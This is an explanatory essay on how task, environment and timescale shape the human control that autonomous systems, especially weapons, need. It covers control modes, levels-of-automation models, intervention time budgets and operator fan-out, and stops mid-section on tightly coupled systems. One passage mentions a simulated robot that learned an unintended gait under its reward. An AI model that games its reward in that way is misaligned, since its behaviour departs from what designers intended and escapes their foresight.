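# How much human control autonomous systems need: task, environment, timescale and the lessons of civilian robotics for weapons

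## What human control is, and the claim that it should vary

Human control over an autonomous system is all the ways people direct, limit, supervise or stop a machine that can act without them. Industrial robots, aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars and guns that shoot down missiles are all autonomous to some extent, and someone has to decide how much control people should keep over each. In August 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of war and uphold the law of armed conflict, rejected the idea of a single standard for all such machines. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), experience with civilian robots suggests that the appropriate form of human control may depend on the task the system performs, the environment in which people use it and, "in particular,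 the timescale over which it operates".

The claim grew out of a round table that the ICRC held in Geneva on 7 and 8 June 2018. Most of the outside participants were university researchers in robotics and AI, from countries including India, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and one came from the AI company DeepMind. States were already discussing limits on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC wanted to learn how people keep civilian robots under control. Its report combines a summary of the discussion with further research, and the ICRC warns that the conclusions are not necessarily those of the participants. The claim is therefore the ICRC's own interpretation of expert opinion and engineering practice. The ICRC words it cautiously, using "may depend", and does not commit itself to a formula.

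Elsewhere in the report, the ICRC is more definite about task and environment, saying that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of either, especially where a failure could kill or injure people or damage property. It gives no such rule for timescale, which covers both speed and duration. Both can weaken control. A machine that acts very fast may leave its supervisor no time to step in, even if it is active for only a few minutes, while one that runs for a long time meets changes in its surroundings that nobody foresaw at the start.

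### Autonomous systems

Roboticists describe an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. Sensors take in information about the surroundings, software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without further human intervention. The processing is called "thinking", but the word implies no understanding here. For example, when the sensors of an air-defence weapon in autonomous mode detect an incoming object, a program checks whether the object's speed and trajectory fall within certain ranges, and the weapon fires if they do.

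Engineers sometimes distinguish "automatic" machines, which repeat fixed actions, from "automated" ones, which adjust to feedback, and "autonomous" ones, which also analyse their own situation. There is no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems, and usage changes over time. People once considered autopilots intelligent but now consider them merely automated. The ICRC uses "autonomous" for any system that interacts with its environment, which is the practical choice for discussing control.

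Given this loop, an autonomous system is by definition partly outside human control. Whoever switches on the air-defence weapon has accepted a rule for firing, but the objects that fly past determine whether the weapon fires, when, and at what. *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, disputes this description, arguing that an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that people wrote, so the software is itself a means of human control. On this view, the user chooses between a decision that a person makes live and a decision procedure that a person fixed earlier.

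The objection is right about who makes the rules, but the user still gives up the chance to look at the particular case before the machine acts. The post acknowledges that the kind of decision humans make changes with the scope of the weapon's operation. Operators may still pick individual targets, or they may make only broad, "policy-like" decisions and leave individual cases to the software. This is close to the ICRC's own claim. How much a user hands over depends on what the system may do and where.

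### When and how people exert control

People can control such a system when they design it, when they activate it and while it operates. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser who prepared the 2019 report, had worked out this scheme for weapons in a 2017 collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). One of his examples is the "active protection" system, a vehicle-mounted weapon that attacks incoming rockets. During development, engineers test it under the conditions in which troops will use it and build in the means to supervise it and switch it off. A commander who decides to activate it in a particular place needs to know how it behaves and whether civilians are near. During operation, control depends on what the design allows. Some weapons that shoot down rockets and mortar shells let an operator look at the projectile on a screen and cancel the attack.

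Much of the control people exert before operation consists of operating limits on a system's tasks or targets, its environment, the area it covers, how long it runs and how many times it may act. A designer can also add a fail-safe, which automatically puts the system in a less dangerous state, for instance when it does not recognise its surroundings.

Control set in advance and control during operation can partly substitute for each other. Limits and fail-safes work only as well as the forecast of what the machine will encounter. During operation, a person can respond to events nobody forecast, if they are there and able to act. Davison therefore argued in UNODA that where design and operating limits cannot ensure a lawful attack, people must still be able to decide while the weapon is running.

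Control during operation has three modes. Under direct control, a person continuously operates the machine, on the spot or remotely, and the functions they control are not autonomous. Examples are a pilot flying an aircraft by hand and a soldier aiming and firing a remote-controlled gun turret.

Under shared control, a person operates some functions and supervises the machine as it performs others. In a civilian example, a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed. In the standard military example, an armed drone flies and navigates by itself while an operator, who may be very far away, chooses the target and fires. According to the ICRC, this arrangement combines people's judgement and grasp of the whole situation with machines' speed and accuracy. It also partly compensates, the ICRC says, for human fatigue and limited attention and for machines' uncertain sensing.

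Under supervisory control, the machine performs the task while a person monitors it and can instruct it, stop it or take over. Specialists also call this a "human on the loop". The supervisor may intervene at different levels, correcting a single function or changing the general goal. Engineers use supervisory control for robots in space and deep under the sea. Its main military use is in air defence, where the weapon engages incoming missiles by itself and an operator can interrupt it.

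These modes describe functions more than whole machines, and real systems do not always fit a single mode, so the label matters less than knowing which function a person still performs. Several countries have deployed "sentry" guns that detect and track people autonomously but wait for a human decision before firing. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, classes these guns as under direct human control. They could equally count as shared control under the ICRC's own definitions, since the machine does the searching.

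### What supervision requires

Of the three modes, supervisory control asks most of the person's foresight. A supervisor has to judge when to step in, which means anticipating what the machine will do next, and that in turn requires some knowledge of what its surroundings will be like. Most real environments are too changeable for this to work perfectly. The ICRC sets three conditions for effective supervision:

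- continuous situational awareness, meaning current knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing;
- enough time to intervene;
- a means of intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls.

These conditions must all be met. An operator with a perfect view and a working stop button has no control if the harm occurs before they can press the button. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm, within which a person must notice, understand, decide and act. The intervention must also be safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing the state of the aircraft may make matters worse. Fail-safes have the same weakness, since a car that brakes to a halt by itself on a busy motorway creates a new danger.

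Even when all three conditions hold, supervision can fail because of how people respond to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that a computer interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions, so that they shift responsibility to the machine. When Cummings wrote, experimenters had already observed automation bias directly, but Cummings proposed the moral buffer only as a possibility, citing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s and military writing on killing at a distance.

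### Reliability and predictability

How much a supervisor or designer can foresee depends on how the machine behaves. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended without failing, while predictability is how well one can foresee its behaviour. The ICRC uses predictability in a narrow sense, which concerns the process (whether the user knows what the machine will do given a certain input), and in a broad sense, which concerns the outcome of using the machine in particular circumstances.

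An anti-personnel landmine can be highly reliable, and highly predictable in the narrow sense, because it goes off whenever a certain weight presses on it. Yet it is very unpredictable in the broad sense, because whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. The same is true of a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, when it searches for radars. It may recognise the right type of radar signal every time and attack nothing else, but the user still does not know which radar it will strike, where, or whether civilians will be close by. A system's general behaviour and effects can also be easy to foresee even though it breaks down often.

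Better engineering can therefore make a machine more reliable, and more predictable in the narrow sense, without enabling its user to foresee what will happen. Broad predictability also depends on the surroundings, so a system that is predictable in one place may not be in another. Operating limits help by reducing the variety of situations the system can meet. A shorter running time gives the surroundings less time to change, and a smaller area contains fewer surprises. Some environments are also simpler to begin with, which the ICRC gives as one reason engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft autopilot predictable than a self-driving car.

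Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and often neither the developer nor the user can say how it reaches its output. As a result, the narrow predictability that simple rule-based machines usually offer also becomes doubtful.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Selecting and attacking targets are a weapon's critical functions, so an armed drone that flies itself but whose operator chooses the target falls outside the definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after activation, an autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors register something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat, speed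 or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use AI. Mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles meet the definition, but software that only advises a person on targets does not.

Boulanin and colleagues list the three duties that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places on anyone who uses a weapon.

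- **Distinction:** the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** the law forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that one can expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
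- **Precautions:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep incidental harm to a minimum, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

These duties bind people, and a commander cannot pass them to a machine. They also require judgements about particular circumstances, which can change. A house that enemy soldiers are using may be a military objective but stop being one when they leave, and civilians may walk up to a tank after a weapon has begun to search for it. The longer the time between activation and attack, the more a commander relies on assumptions that may no longer be true. In the negotiations on autonomous weapons, many participants have used "meaningful human control" to mean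 control that is more than nominal and is enough to preserve human judgement and responsibility, but what would meet that standard is disputed.

### The control a situation calls for and the control that is possible

The amount of control a situation calls for depends on what the machine might do wrong and who would suffer for it. This is separate from how much control a person can exercise, which depends on such things as signal delay, the speed of events and the limits of attention. The ICRC's sentence about timescale could mean either that fast systems need a different form of control or that they permit only certain forms.

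The amount of human control that is possible can differ from the amount that is needed. Engineers put deep-sea and space robots under supervisory control because communication delays rule out direct or shared control, so their choice is not evidence that the work needs less human involvement. The same problem arises in missile defence, where lives are at stake. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it might be preferable to keep people in direct control of targeting, since people perform better when they are actively involved than when they only watch. They add that this may be impossible where human reactions are too slow, as with incoming missiles. A missile's speed reduces the control an operator can exercise, but it does not make shooting at the wrong aircraft any less serious.

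It is relatively harmless if people could exercise more control than a situation requires. A worker could in principle steer a welding robot by hand through every movement, but does not need to if the robot repeats one task inside a locked cage. The difficult cases are those that require more control than anyone can exercise. Designers can then try to make more control possible, and the ICRC suggests safeguards that would always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before a weapon attacks. Users can reduce the control required by narrowing the targets, the area and the running time or by keeping civilians away. If people still cannot exercise enough control, users have to decide whether to use the system at all.

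## Models of how task and environment limit autonomy

Engineers had to describe how a person and a computer share a job long before anyone negotiated over autonomous weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The report includes a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Most later models are either refinements of this scale or reactions against it.

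### Ten levels and four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in roughly these terms:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
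5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and does everything, ignoring the person.

The effect of an operator doing nothing reverses between levels 5 and 6. A sentry gun at level 5 needs the operator's consent to fire, so it holds its fire if the operator has left the room. An air-defence weapon at level 6 fires unless the operator cancels the shot.

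The scale concerns deciding and acting, but machines also gather and interpret much of the information used to make a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer sets a level of automation for each, from fully manual to fully automatic. A collision warning in a car, for example, acquires and analyses information automatically but leaves the driver to decide and to brake.

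To choose the levels, the designer first considers how they would affect the operator. Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and it can overload them, leave them unaware of what is happening, make them complacent or let their skills fade. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria. For air traffic control, the main example, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the equipment is reliable. They advised that automation should only suggest decisions, unless the risk is low. For weapons, there is a case for putting the secondary criteria first, because the people who suffer the consequences of a wrong decision are not the operators.

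### One drone in two places

The four functions do not include the surroundings, which come in when a designer asks what could go wrong. Suppose a company uses a drone to look for cracks in a storage tank, which stands in an empty, fenced yard on a calm day. It then sends the same drone to inspect the underside of a road bridge. Boats pass below, the wind gusts between the piers, and the steel deck blocks satellite positioning. The company might set the levels like this:

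| Function | Storage tank | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The drone photographs the whole surface on a programmed route | The operator directs the camera, because shadows and poor positioning leave gaps |
| Analysing it | Software marks the cracks, and an inspector checks a sample | Software marks possible cracks, and an inspector checks every image |
| Deciding | The drone goes back for a closer look and reports this afterwards (level 7) | The drone proposes a closer look and waits for approval (level 5) |
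| Acting | The drone flies itself | The operator sets each approach, and the drone holds itself steady |

The harder environment increases the need for human control more for some functions than for others. Decisions need more human involvement because a bad one could send the drone into a boat. Errors of analysis matter less during the flight, since an inspector can correct them back at the office. Holding the drone steady stays automatic, because gusts call for many small corrections a second and software makes them better than a person can. The bridge also shows that a situation can call for more human control than is possible. Its steel makes the operator's judgement more valuable but may also interrupt the radio link, so the drone needs a fail-safe for when nobody can reach it.

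### Putting the surroundings on the scale

A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework in 2003. Its users score a system on separate axes for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the coordination they require. Environmental difficulty includes terrain, weather and moving objects. Independence depends partly on how often the operator has to interact with the machine. The combined scale runs from remote control to a machine that completes the most complex missions in extreme conditions with almost no human help.

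An ALFUS level therefore applies only to a particular mission and place, and the drone's score at the storage tank would not carry over to the bridge. But the framework measures capability, so a high score means that engineers have managed to do without a person and doesn't settle whether they should.

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers address that choice more directly in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They ask a designer to decide which task the robot will perform, then how much of the sensing, planning and acting it should do. The designer uses the answers to place the robot on a ten-point scale from manual operation to full autonomy, then considers how that level would affect the people involved, including their trust, workload and situational awareness. The choice also depends on how critical the task is, who will be accountable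 for it and how complex the environment is. The procedure puts sensible questions in a sensible order, but two careful designers could still reach different answers.

### Why complexity calls for more control

The ICRC concludes that no universal model exists for how best to divide work between people and autonomous machines. It relies instead on its general rule that more complex tasks or environments need more direct human control, mostly because of the limits on what engineers can test.

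In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for the Australian defence department, Pilling (2015) orders machines by how uncertain their surroundings are. "Automatic" systems, such as basic traffic lights, are at the simple end. They have few inputs, each with few possible values, and a fixed output for every combination. For example, if a set of lights has five on-off inputs, from pedestrian buttons and sensors under the road, and eight internal states, an engineer can check all 2⁵ × 8 = 256 cases.

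A machine's surroundings might vary in twenty ways, such as the light, the wind and the distance to the nearest person. If each can take only ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible situations. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years to test them all.

Engineers can therefore test only a sample, and the ICRC points out that they cannot even know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have covered. Simulation adds cases, but its designers have to know the critical scenarios and recreate them faithfully, and the simulation itself needs testing. Any figure these tests produce is an estimate. When the machine meets a situation outside the sample, neither its designer nor its supervisor can be confident of what it will do, whereas a person in direct control can at least respond to the situation as it is.

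This argument assumes that people handle unforeseen situations better than machines do. Whether they do depends on the task and can change as software improves. The ICRC itself notes that developers are using more complex software so that people can tolerate more autonomy in difficult settings.

A machine in a complex environment must be able to adapt, for example by working out its own route to a given destination. To adapt, it needs more sensors and more elaborate programs, which make its behaviour harder to predict even when the programs follow fixed rules. Machine learning makes prediction harder still. In one simulation that the ICRC describes, developers rewarded a six-legged robot for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground, and it learned to flip over and walk on its elbows.

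### Simple devices with unpredictable effects

A simple task does not guarantee a foreseeable outcome, which is why the rule refers to the task *or* the environment. An anti-personnel landmine has about the simplest task a machine can have, yet nobody can foresee its victims, a problem that a better fuse would not have solved. The US Defense Department's law of war manual says that mines may be regarded as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". According to the ICRC, this kind of unpredictability led to indiscriminate effects in most places where armed forces used anti-personnel mines, and then to the 1997 treaty that banned them.

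The radar-hunting loitering munition is far more sophisticated but has the same weakness. Its makers can measure on a test range how often it recognises the right signal, but not what it will find in a war. The user therefore cannot predict most of its effects from evidence that it is reliable, and has to judge the rest from knowledge of the place and the people in it.

### Autopilots and self-driving cars

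In civilian transport, an aircraft autopilot and a self-driving car both steer a fast vehicle with people inside, but the autopilot is much easier to make predictable. An autopilot that holds an altitude and heading deals mainly with the state of the aircraft and the air around it. Traffic controllers keep other aircraft at a distance, and there are no pedestrians to avoid. A car has to handle cyclists, roadworks, worn lane markings and drivers who wave one another through.

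The hardest events for a car are "edge cases", rare situations that may make the system fail. The ICRC reports that collecting enough data on them may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens no more than once in 100 million kilometres, testers must drive about 300 million kilometres without seeing it. This is because, if a failure happens at random *p* times per kilometre on average, the chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. The roads and the software must also stay much the same throughout, or the early kilometres lose some of their value as evidence.

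When the ICRC wrote in 2019, regulators had stringent methods for approving autopilots but had not yet extended them to self-driving cars. Companies have since put driverless taxis into service, but typically in areas they chose and mapped beforehand, which simplifies the environment and makes the car more capable.

### Objections to a single scale

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Defense Department abandon "levels of autonomy". The board gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, and its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels. It found the studies unhelpful to designers because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The studies also implied that a vehicle could work at one level for a whole mission. A system can be at several levels at once, as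 when an armed drone navigates by itself while a person selects the target.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a related objection in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), arguing that autonomy has more than one dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A car that can park itself but waits for the driver's command is self-sufficient but not self-directed. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams the house and gets stuck under the sofa is the reverse. A single number cannot describe both machines properly, and a weapon like the vacuum cleaner would be much more worrying than one like the car.

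The usual reply is to set levels function by function, as Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed in 2000. The Defense Science Board reached a similar position, despite its hostility to levels. It wanted designers to assign each function explicitly to the person or the computer, and to let that assignment change during a mission depending on factors such as environmental complexity and required response time. These factors are close to the ICRC's, although the board thought US forces were using too little autonomy. Agreement between two bodies with such different aims is a good reason to take the factors seriously.

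The board also warned that a gain in one area can cause a loss in another. Software that finds the most precise answer for conditions its designers understand may become brittle and fail badly when conditions change. An allocation that looks efficient for the expected mission can therefore be wrong if the mission turns out differently.

Dividing the work into functions still leaves some difficulties. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. One likely problem is that the functions affect each other, since an operator who no longer gathers the information may make poor decisions. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening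 and learning from experience, and concludes that no single model covers them all.

### Control without an operator

In all these models, more autonomy for the machine means a smaller role for the person operating it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people can have meaningful control over a system even when nobody is operating it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, builds on the two conditions they set:

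- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons and intentions, including their moral reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can and cannot do, be able to act, and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

A driverless metro train in a closed tunnel can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions with no driver aboard. It meets the tracking condition because it acts on its engineers' and operating company's wish to keep passengers safe, staying in the station while a door is open. It meets the tracing condition because identifiable people understand its limits and answer for it. A landmine fails the tracking condition because it responds only to weight, although the soldier who buried it may want to stop enemy troops and spare children. A machine with a supervisor sitting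 beside a stop button may fail the tracing condition if nobody has told the supervisor what the machine cannot do.

Task and environment also determine how many reasons the system has to track. In the tunnel there are few, and engineers can provide for nearly all of them. A weapon near a village would have to respond to a soldier's attempt to surrender, a farmer carrying a tool that looks like a rifle, and much else that is hard to list in advance. The two conditions permit control without an operator, but they are harder to meet in the same situations where the complexity rule requires direct control.

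Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried to make these ideas usable by engineers in any field. Calvert's framework places the machine, its user and any remote supervisor at the centre. The designers, manufacturers, trainers and operating environment surround them, and regulators, government and society are further out. People in the outer layers exert "distal" control, for instance by changing the software, the training or the law after an accident. Calvert also sets out nine principles, including tracking and tracing, clear roles for person and machine, and redundancy, or backups in case a part of the system or its user fails.

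Calvert derived the principles from literature on defence, automated driving and healthcare, and consulted six experts on which related concepts to include. The result maps who can influence a system, but no trial shows that using it improves control. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing and that each field must supply its own details. Distal control is also slow, so a regulator can have a weapon's software changed after a bad attack but cannot call off the attack itself.

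### An order without a threshold

The models are most useful for comparing cases that differ in one respect. The drone needs more human control at the bridge than at the storage tank, because its task is the same but the surroundings are harder. The models cannot rank some other pairs, because complexity has no common unit. For example, they cannot show whether a surgical robot performing a complex task in an orderly room needs closer control than a delivery robot performing a simple task on a crowded pavement.

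It also cannot determine how much control is enough. The ICRC gives the example of a car whose software identifies an object as "94% pedestrian". It is unclear whether the figure should have to be 99.9 per cent, or how anyone could be certain of reaching that level when the figure is only an estimate. Better measurement would narrow the uncertainty, but somebody would still have to decide what risk is acceptable and who may be exposed to it.

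Calvert describes a 2021 proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that came closer to a usable rule for weapons. They suggest "if-then" statements in which the "if" part specifies the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part names the human action required. Users would have to state their thresholds openly, but the format does not specify where to set them.

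Systems at the same level can also differ in how much time they give a person to intervene. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, the person has limited time to veto the computer's action, but that could mean two seconds or two hours.

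## Models of how much time a person has to intervene

Speed and duration, the two parts of timescale, limit a supervisor in different ways and need separate models, though writers on human control often conflate them. An undersea survey vehicle, for example, may travel at walking pace for weeks, so its operator would have time to correct almost any mistake but may be asleep when it happens.

### The time budget for a single action

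Supervision can prevent a particular harm only if the steps of intervening fit into the time budget:

time to notice + understand + decide + act + link delay + machine's stopping time < time from first sign of trouble to irreversible harm

Link delay counts in both directions, since the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. The table shows three cases, with times in seconds. All the figures are illustrative, not measured.

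| | Car at 108 km/h | Short-range missile defence | Slow undersea vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign to harm | 4.0 | 10 | 600 |
| Machine's own response | 2.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Link delay | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Time left for the person | 1.9 | 5 | 570 |
| Time the person needs | 1.5 | 7 | 250 |

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 120 metres ahead, which its software has not recognised. Braking takes about 64 metres, which leaves the driver 56 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to press the pedal. That is just enough time for a driver who is watching the road, but not for one who is reading a message. At half the speed the driver would have 6.9 seconds, because the car would take twice as long to reach the lorry and need only a quarter of the braking distance.

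In the second case, a radar detects an object 6 kilometres away, approaching at 600 metres per second. The weapon must start to respond within five seconds to destroy it at a safe distance, but the operator needs seven seconds to judge what it is. The operator therefore has no control over the first shot, whether the weapon needs approval to fire or fires unless the operator objects. If it needs approval, a real missile will get through. If it fires unless the operator objects, the operator cannot identify a friendly aircraft that the software has mistaken for a missile in time to stop the shot.

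An undersea vehicle moving at one metre per second will reach a cable 600 metres away in ten minutes. If it exchanges sound signals with a ship 15 kilometres off, which take about ten seconds each way, its operator has more than twice the time needed to intervene. But if it could report only when it surfaced, every half-hour, it might hit the cable before anyone knew of the danger. Even a slow machine is therefore controllable only if the link is fast enough. In space the link can be far slower than the task: one engineer whom Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed for *Robot, Take the Joystick* described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations lasting only minutes.

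The time a person needs also depends on what they were doing beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) count a fighter pilot's decision to fire a missile as meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to make it. The pilot is already following the engagement, and so has noticed and understood much of what matters before those seconds begin. Five seconds may be enough for the pilot but far too little for a supervisor who has watched an uneventful screen for three hours and must first work out what has changed.

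### How errors add up over time

Even if each action is slow, a machine that runs for longer has more opportunities to make a mistake. A simple model of this exposure is:

expected wrong actions = non-targets met per hour × hours of running × chance of error at each meeting

Suppose an armed drone patrols 100 square kilometres for five hours. It meets 20 civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes one in a thousand for a military vehicle. The expected number of wrong attacks is 20 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.1, or one for every ten patrols. Halving the duration halves this to 0.05. Halving the area has the same effect if the drone then meets half as many civilian vehicles, and halving both reduces the number to 0.025.

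The gain from a smaller area depends on how the drone searches. If it flies at a constant speed, it may pass over the same vehicles twice as often, and each pass is another chance for error. But the risk falls by much more than half if the commander gives up the half that contains the only town.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Even if both had the same sensor and software, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to come across the wrong radar. However, it destroys itself when it attacks, so each Harpy can make at most one wrong attack. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles could keep making wrong attacks until it ran out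 of missiles. Scharre also imagines a drone that searches for just as long but needs a person to approve each target. A wrong attack would then require a mistake by both the person and the machine, so a long running time would be much less dangerous.

A weapon with a small chance of error can still make many errors if it has many encounters. At a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces, a million encounters would produce 100 wrong attacks, yet Scharre notes that policymakers might think a weapon fairly safe if tests showed that rate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Their actual error rate was far lower than 1 in 10,000, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft.

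The exposure model assumes that the rate of encounters and the chance of error stay constant, but they often change. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of people going to market at seven, so the last hour of a patrol can be more dangerous than all the earlier hours combined.

The model also gives only an average, which hides the danger of errors that occur together. Suppose an army has a thousand identical weapons, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a wrong attack on a given day. If the errors are independent, the army can expect about one a day and will almost never see more than five. If they all come from one software flaw that a rare condition triggers, there will be no wrong attacks on 999 days out of a thousand, and every weapon will make one on the remaining day. The average is one a day in both cases. Scharre regards the risk of simultaneous errors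 as an important difference between machines and people, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

An enemy makes the model even less reliable. Testers measure the chance of error in situations they choose, but an opponent who discovers what fools the weapon can present it with that situation every time, so a one-in-a-thousand error could become nearly certain.

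The chance of a rare failure is hard to estimate even without an enemy. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Halving a patrol's duration is a modest precaution when the estimated chance of error could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The model is better for comparing two ways of using the same weapon than for showing that either is safe.

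### How many machines one person can supervise

A person who supervises several machines has less time for each. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define this as the expected time a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. "Interaction time" is the expected time the person must then spend on the robot to restore its performance. "Fan-out" is the number of robots one person can manage:

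fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For example, if each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, fan-out is 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to three others. The formula applies to identical robots that do not depend on each other. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others.

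Crandall and colleagues expect neglect time to shorten as the surroundings become more complex, for instance when a robot has to navigate clutter and many branching paths. If clutter cut the neglect time in the example to three minutes, fan-out would fall to two. A complex environment can therefore take up more of a supervisor's time even if the robot moves no faster.

Neglect time also depends on how much deterioration the designer will accept. A cleaning robot can miss a few corners before anyone needs to step in, but even one wrong attack by a weapon would be unacceptable. Because neglect time is an average, a robot with a neglect time of nine minutes may sometimes need help after one.

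The original formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that robots spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another or because the operator has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

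Adding three minutes of waiting to the example would give 9 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 2.5, so the operator could manage two robots instead of four. The time the operator spends working out what to do is also a kind of waiting, but the interaction time already includes it.

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Problems the operator had not noticed caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, while queues caused 35 seconds. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the software assisted the operator. The drop was smallest when the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.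 But they suggest that making robots quicker to instruct will not help much if the operator doesn't notice which one needs attention.

Fan-out can also leave an operator with no spare time. In the original example, four robots that each need three minutes of attention in every twelve would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Three robots would take up 75 per cent, so a 70 per cent limit would also allow only two.

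Researchers disagree about whether fan-out models overestimate how many robots one operator can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports, from mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as fan-out, partly because a good schedule makes better use of the operator's time. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common models give estimates that are too high. They distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. An operator who trusts a robot too little will waste time checking it, while one who trusts it too much will leave it alone after it has begun to fail.

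A schedule can improve the average without helping in an emergency. Both sides of this dispute leave this out, though it is important for a supervisor of weapons. For example, a supervisor can easily manage two drones that each need attention once an hour, unless both need a decision within the same ten seconds.

### Damage before a person regains control

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" when a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving people little time to step in. If the system is also complex, its parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected. Perrow argued that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning they may be rare but will happen eventually.

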